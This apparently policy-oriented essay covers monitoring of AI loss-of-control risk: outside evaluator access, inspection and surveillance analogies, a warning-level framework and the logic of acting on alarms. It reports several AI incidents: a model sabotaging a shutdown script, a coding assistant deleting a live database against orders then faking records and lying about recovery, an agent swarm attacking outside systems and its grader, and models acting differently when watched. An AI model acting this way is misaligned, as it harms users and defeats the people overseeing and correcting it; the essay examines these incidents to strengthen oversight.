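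The terms of METR's access changed during the autumn. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days to test the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the summary. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

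Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic could still redact confidential information under the new terms, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the missing material was important to the findings, which is a real improvement on a veto. The October review was based on one document and appeared without redactions. The November assessment of research acceleration was based on far more evidence, but redactions removed most of what METR had found most informative. The public could therefore check much less of the basis for METR's conclusions, even though better access had made that basis firmer.

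Outside reviews have also made Anthropic examine itself more carefully. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system, which its own scan had missed. In May, METR agreed with an earlier risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied instead on later tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report as a result.

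Most outside testing still takes place just before a company releases a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were each using internally during a fixed month. METR (2026) considers such periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. Periodic assessments also allow comparison between companies, but these four took part voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could have declined.

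### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. How quickly it aims to detect diversion depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into part of a bomb. The goal is about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, which needs more processing, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

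AI regulators could choose how often to check in the same way. The table shows how much an indicator that doubles every d months would grow between two checks.

| Time between checks | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

Under the June draft, audits would take place twice a year. An indicator that doubles every two months could rise from an eighth of the threshold to the threshold between audits, so auditors would have to raise the alarm at an eighth or check more often. California's quarterly summaries suit the present pace better, though an indicator can grow noticeably even in a month.

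AI models are harder for inspectors to count than nuclear material, which is scarce, hard to make and leaves physical traces. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them onto a disk. Inspectors could count chips, the nearest equivalent, but the same number of chips produces a more capable model every year.

A tester who sees only the model that a company is about to release is in much the same position as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors regularly visited the buildings that Iraq declared at its Tuwaitha site, but discovered only after the war that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at the same site. States later agreed on an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places.

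The agency's access also depends on consent. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The inspectors could not prevent the test, but their expulsion was a clear warning. If an AI company suddenly shut out its evaluators, outsiders would have similar reason for alarm, provided the evaluators were free to tell them.

### The comparison with disease surveillance

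Disease surveillance is closer to monitoring AI systems in use. Clinics report cases using common definitions, and laboratories and officials look for unusual clusters. Under the International Health Regulations, a state has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event. If the event may be an international emergency, the state then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

SARS began in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the WHO until the following February. Governments later strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks, and the WHO can now act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. An AI regulator with a similar right could ask a company about an incident that a user had posted online, without waiting for the company to decide that it was serious.

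Disease surveillance works best when many mild cases come before a large outbreak. AI incidents may follow that pattern if agents misbehave in small ways first, as they did in 2026, but an agent that can hide its actions could leave few mild cases to count. Unlike a virus, a model may also behave differently when it is being monitored.

AI companies have a reason to keep quiet about safety incidents, since an honest report can drive away customers or bring stricter rules. Governments often hesitate to report disease outbreaks for a similar reason, as other countries may ban trade and travel in response. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating prompt reports of near misses leniently and punishing concealment.

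### Independence, secrecy and staff

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time and METR has no authority over the company. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

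Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor can demand records that a bank would prefer to withhold, whereas Anthropic dropped METR's planned review of the company's safety spending before METR had reached a conclusion. METR has still done useful work. It published an unfavourable view of Anthropic's evidence even though the company had the right to veto the review, and its request for transcripts uncovered a previously unknown incident.

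Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR works unpaid, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that specialises in internal evidence still needs companies to grant it access. Six people are also very few for a company that runs about 30,000 agents at once, or about 5,000 per evaluator. They can examine samples and check the company's methods, but Anthropic's own systems have to do nearly all the monitoring.

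In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to ask evaluators mainly to verify safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in the industry could judge the evaluators as well as the company. Publishing the evidence would answer some of Gyges's concerns about independence, since readers would not have to trust METR's judgement, but it would not help where a company redacts the evidence.

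A regulator could read the redacted material, but there are good arguments against giving governments the main role. Governments struggle to hire people whom AI companies pay far more. A government office holding several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. Its priorities can also change with an election or a reorganisation, as the renaming of the US institute suggests.

Governments have their own interests in powerful AI. Whittlestone and Clark proposed using the measurements to compare countries and to gain a "strategic edge" in security. Officials who find that a model is unusually good at hacking may want to use it rather than restrict it. Government testing also carries risks, as the incident during AISI's hacking exercise in July showed.

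These objections are stronger against a government that does all the testing itself than against one that has a legal right to the results. A government needs only a modest staff to require companies to admit outside evaluators and to disclose internal models and near misses. Whittlestone and Clark similarly recommended that governments decide what to measure and outside organisations do much of the measuring. Their proposal did not include a right to look inside the companies. The EU has since given itself part of that right, but the United States has not.

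## Turning a signal into a warning and a decision

An evaluator or regulator who gets a worrying result still has to judge how serious it is and decide what to do about it. Intelligence services face the same problem with signs of an enemy attack, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the services' method to AI.

### The indications-and-warning framework

During the Cold War, American analysts worked out what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and then watched for those preparations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, keep the method's distinction between an indicator (something to watch for) and an indication (evidence that it is happening). They propose seven indicators for AI, based mainly on closed discussions with companies and researchers.

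| Indicator | Behaviour | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the user is |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Return to old behaviour after a safety update |
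| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or help beyond what is allowed | Unexpected network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal nobody intended | Success in training, harm in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | Subtle changes in truthfulness or compliance |

Analysts then place the evidence on a scale, much as Britain's security service does with terrorist threats.

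| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
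| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

Evidence moves up the scale as a behaviour spreads from the laboratory into ordinary use, recurs, and combines with other behaviours. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 laboratory trials. Despite the high rate, this result on its own is Level 1 evidence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

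One of the framework's own cases shows how much this leaves to judgement. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake records and falsely claimed that the database could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify deception, self-preservation and scheming as indicators in this case. These indicators, together with the concealment and the harm, match much of the description of Level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. The damage was also reversible, which rules out Level 4 by Verma's test.

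The difficulty is that one scale measures both how serious a case is and how common such cases are. The descriptions also don't make clear whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and they leave the question of how to respond to a warning to later publications. They acknowledge that dangers may take forms nobody listed, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

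### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 2% are dangerous. The test raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not dangerous | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about one in four. In general, if b is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of harmless models that set it off,

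probability that an alarm is real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Most alarms are false because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching every dangerous model. If the test caught all 20 dangerous models but raised the same number of false alarms, 29% of alarms would be real. If it still caught 16 but flagged only 1% of harmless models, 62% of alarms would be real.

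The result also depends heavily on b, which nobody knows for loss of control. If b is 0.2%, about one alarm in 32 is real, and if b is 10%, almost two in three are. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore accept the same test result and reach different decisions.

### When acting is worthwhile

A response can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false. Let p be the probability of danger, C the cost of the response, and L the loss that the response would avert if the danger were real. Acting pays on average when

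p × L > C, or p > C / L.

After one alarm, p is 24.6%, so acting is worthwhile if the loss averted is more than about four times the cost. Without any test, p is 2%, and the loss averted would have to be more than 50 times the cost.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. By this rule, a 5% probability justifies any response that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it averts. That easily justifies better monitoring and could justify much more if the loss is a catastrophe. But L includes only the part of the catastrophe that the response would prevent, which is often the most uncertain number in the calculation.

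The rule also leaves out how false alarms affect later decisions. A company that has stopped work for 49 false alarms may ignore the next real one. This is a reason to begin with a less disruptive response and save the more disruptive one until there is more evidence.

### What a second indicator adds

Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. An alarm is 16 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one (0.80 / 0.05), so each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 16. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 16 to 49 after one alarm, and reach 256 to 49 after two, which is a probability of 84%. Acting is then worthwhile even if the loss averted is only 1.2 times the cost of acting. If the first test raises an alarm but the second does not, the probability is about 6%.

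The next table compares two responses, in arbitrary units. A short delay for more tests causes a loss of 5, and a long halt causes a loss of 50. If the danger is real, the delay prevents a loss of 40 and the halt prevents a loss of 100.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Average gain from delay | Average gain from halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | −4.2 | −48.0 |
| One alarm | 25% | 4.8 | −25.4 |
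| Two alarms | 84% | 28.6 | 33.9 |

With these values, the company should delay after one alarm and halt after two.

Requiring two alarms before any response would be a mistake. If two independent tests each catch 80% of dangerous models, both would flag only 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8). Waiting for the second result also leaves less time to respond.

It is hard to make two tests independent. They may share a software flaw, or a model may detect that both are tests. Suppose that when the first test gives a false alarm, the second also does so half the time instead of 5% of the time. Two alarms then raise the probability of danger to only 34%. A laboratory test and a search of records from ordinary use probably share fewer errors than two laboratory tests by the same team.

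### Commitments made in advance

A company can decide how to respond before any alarm, and before a launch date or a large investment depends on the decision. It can then publish a commitment to take a specific action if a model reaches a specific threshold. OceanGate had gauges but no rule of this kind. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss would apply one such rule to several companies.

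These commitments are weak when the threshold is vague. For example, METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up fell on both sides of the company's threshold, so Anthropic could argue in good faith that it had not reached the threshold.

Companies also usually judge themselves, and they weigh the risks differently from the public. A company bears most of the cost of a delay, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. If it counts only a tenth of the loss as its own, after one alarm it will act only if the total loss averted is about 40 times the cost of the delay, instead of four times. An outside evaluator can correct a biased reading of the test, but only a law or a binding contract can make the company act against its interest.

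Competition weakens commitments further. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards. In the formula, stopping alone has about the same cost but averts much less. If the halt in the table averted 10 instead of 100 because rivals continued, it would not be worth its cost of 50 even if the danger were certain.

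The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this kind of reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He supports SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended. Raising awareness matters because a leading company that stopped might avert more by influencing governments and rivals than through its own restraint. Nobody has measured that influence, so the value of 10 could be far too low. But whatever the value, Anthropic's argument has a serious drawback, because every leading company can use it, and then none of them stops.

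### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

If one company would achieve too little by stopping alone, companies could slow down together. Amodei (2026) called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

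Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible agreements of this kind: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, which Amodei thought most feasible, shared testing before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

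Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He now considers an extra year or two very valuable, because current models show many of the failures that researchers need to study. His argument against slowing down early doesn't apply to measuring early, since a company would need regular measurements to know when its models had become informative enough for a delay to be useful.

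According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the proposal within hours. ABC News reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too and saw no need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. It also lists obstacles, including competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

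Some critics objected to the proposal because of who made it. Trent thinks a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially on a plan from the leading company. These objections apply more strongly to limits that the companies would set and check themselves than to outside evaluators, who impose a burden on the leading companies first.

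Häggström objects that slowing down is not enough. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near a cliff whose position nobody knows, and argues that the driver should stop rather than slow down. The comparison fits if monitoring gives no useful warning. If monitoring does give some warning, slower development leaves more time to respond, though the benefit depends on how much development slows.

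### What has happened since

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore supports outside checks but does little for the slowdown that Amodei wanted. An agreement with China also looked unlikely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared a week after the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents.

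In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and a controlled pace of development. To limit self-improvement, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

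Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence that a company in a race can slow down alone, although Anthropic chose the length itself and had made no binding promise.

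A waiting period has an advantage over an if-then commitment because it applies even if no test has detected a danger. Its value depends on its length. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, waiting 14 days after each one gains only 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would gain 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions. Fourteen days contain ten working days, which is how long METR had to test Claude Mythos 5.1. A wait of that length could cover one outside evaluation but would leave no time to discuss the result or prepare a response.

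### Preparing for an emergency

A warning may come too late for a delay to help, and responders then have to contain a system already out of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found weaknesses at each stage. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and people could modify downloadable models with little oversight. There was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

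Firewalls and malware detection are essential, but Somani and colleagues thought they might not be enough to contain a system, particularly one that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting. Developers should set out who takes over as an incident worsens, hold regular exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

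California and the EU have since made some of these measures mandatory, including incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's levels provide common terms for escalation but do not oblige anyone to act when the level rises.

Exercises and containment plans can also make false alarms less disruptive. If a company has practised isolating a model and can restore its service within an hour, it can reasonably act on alarms even when only one in four is real. If isolating the model would cut off hospitals and banks for a week, the company will probably wait for a second alarm, and by then the model may have copied itself elsewhere.
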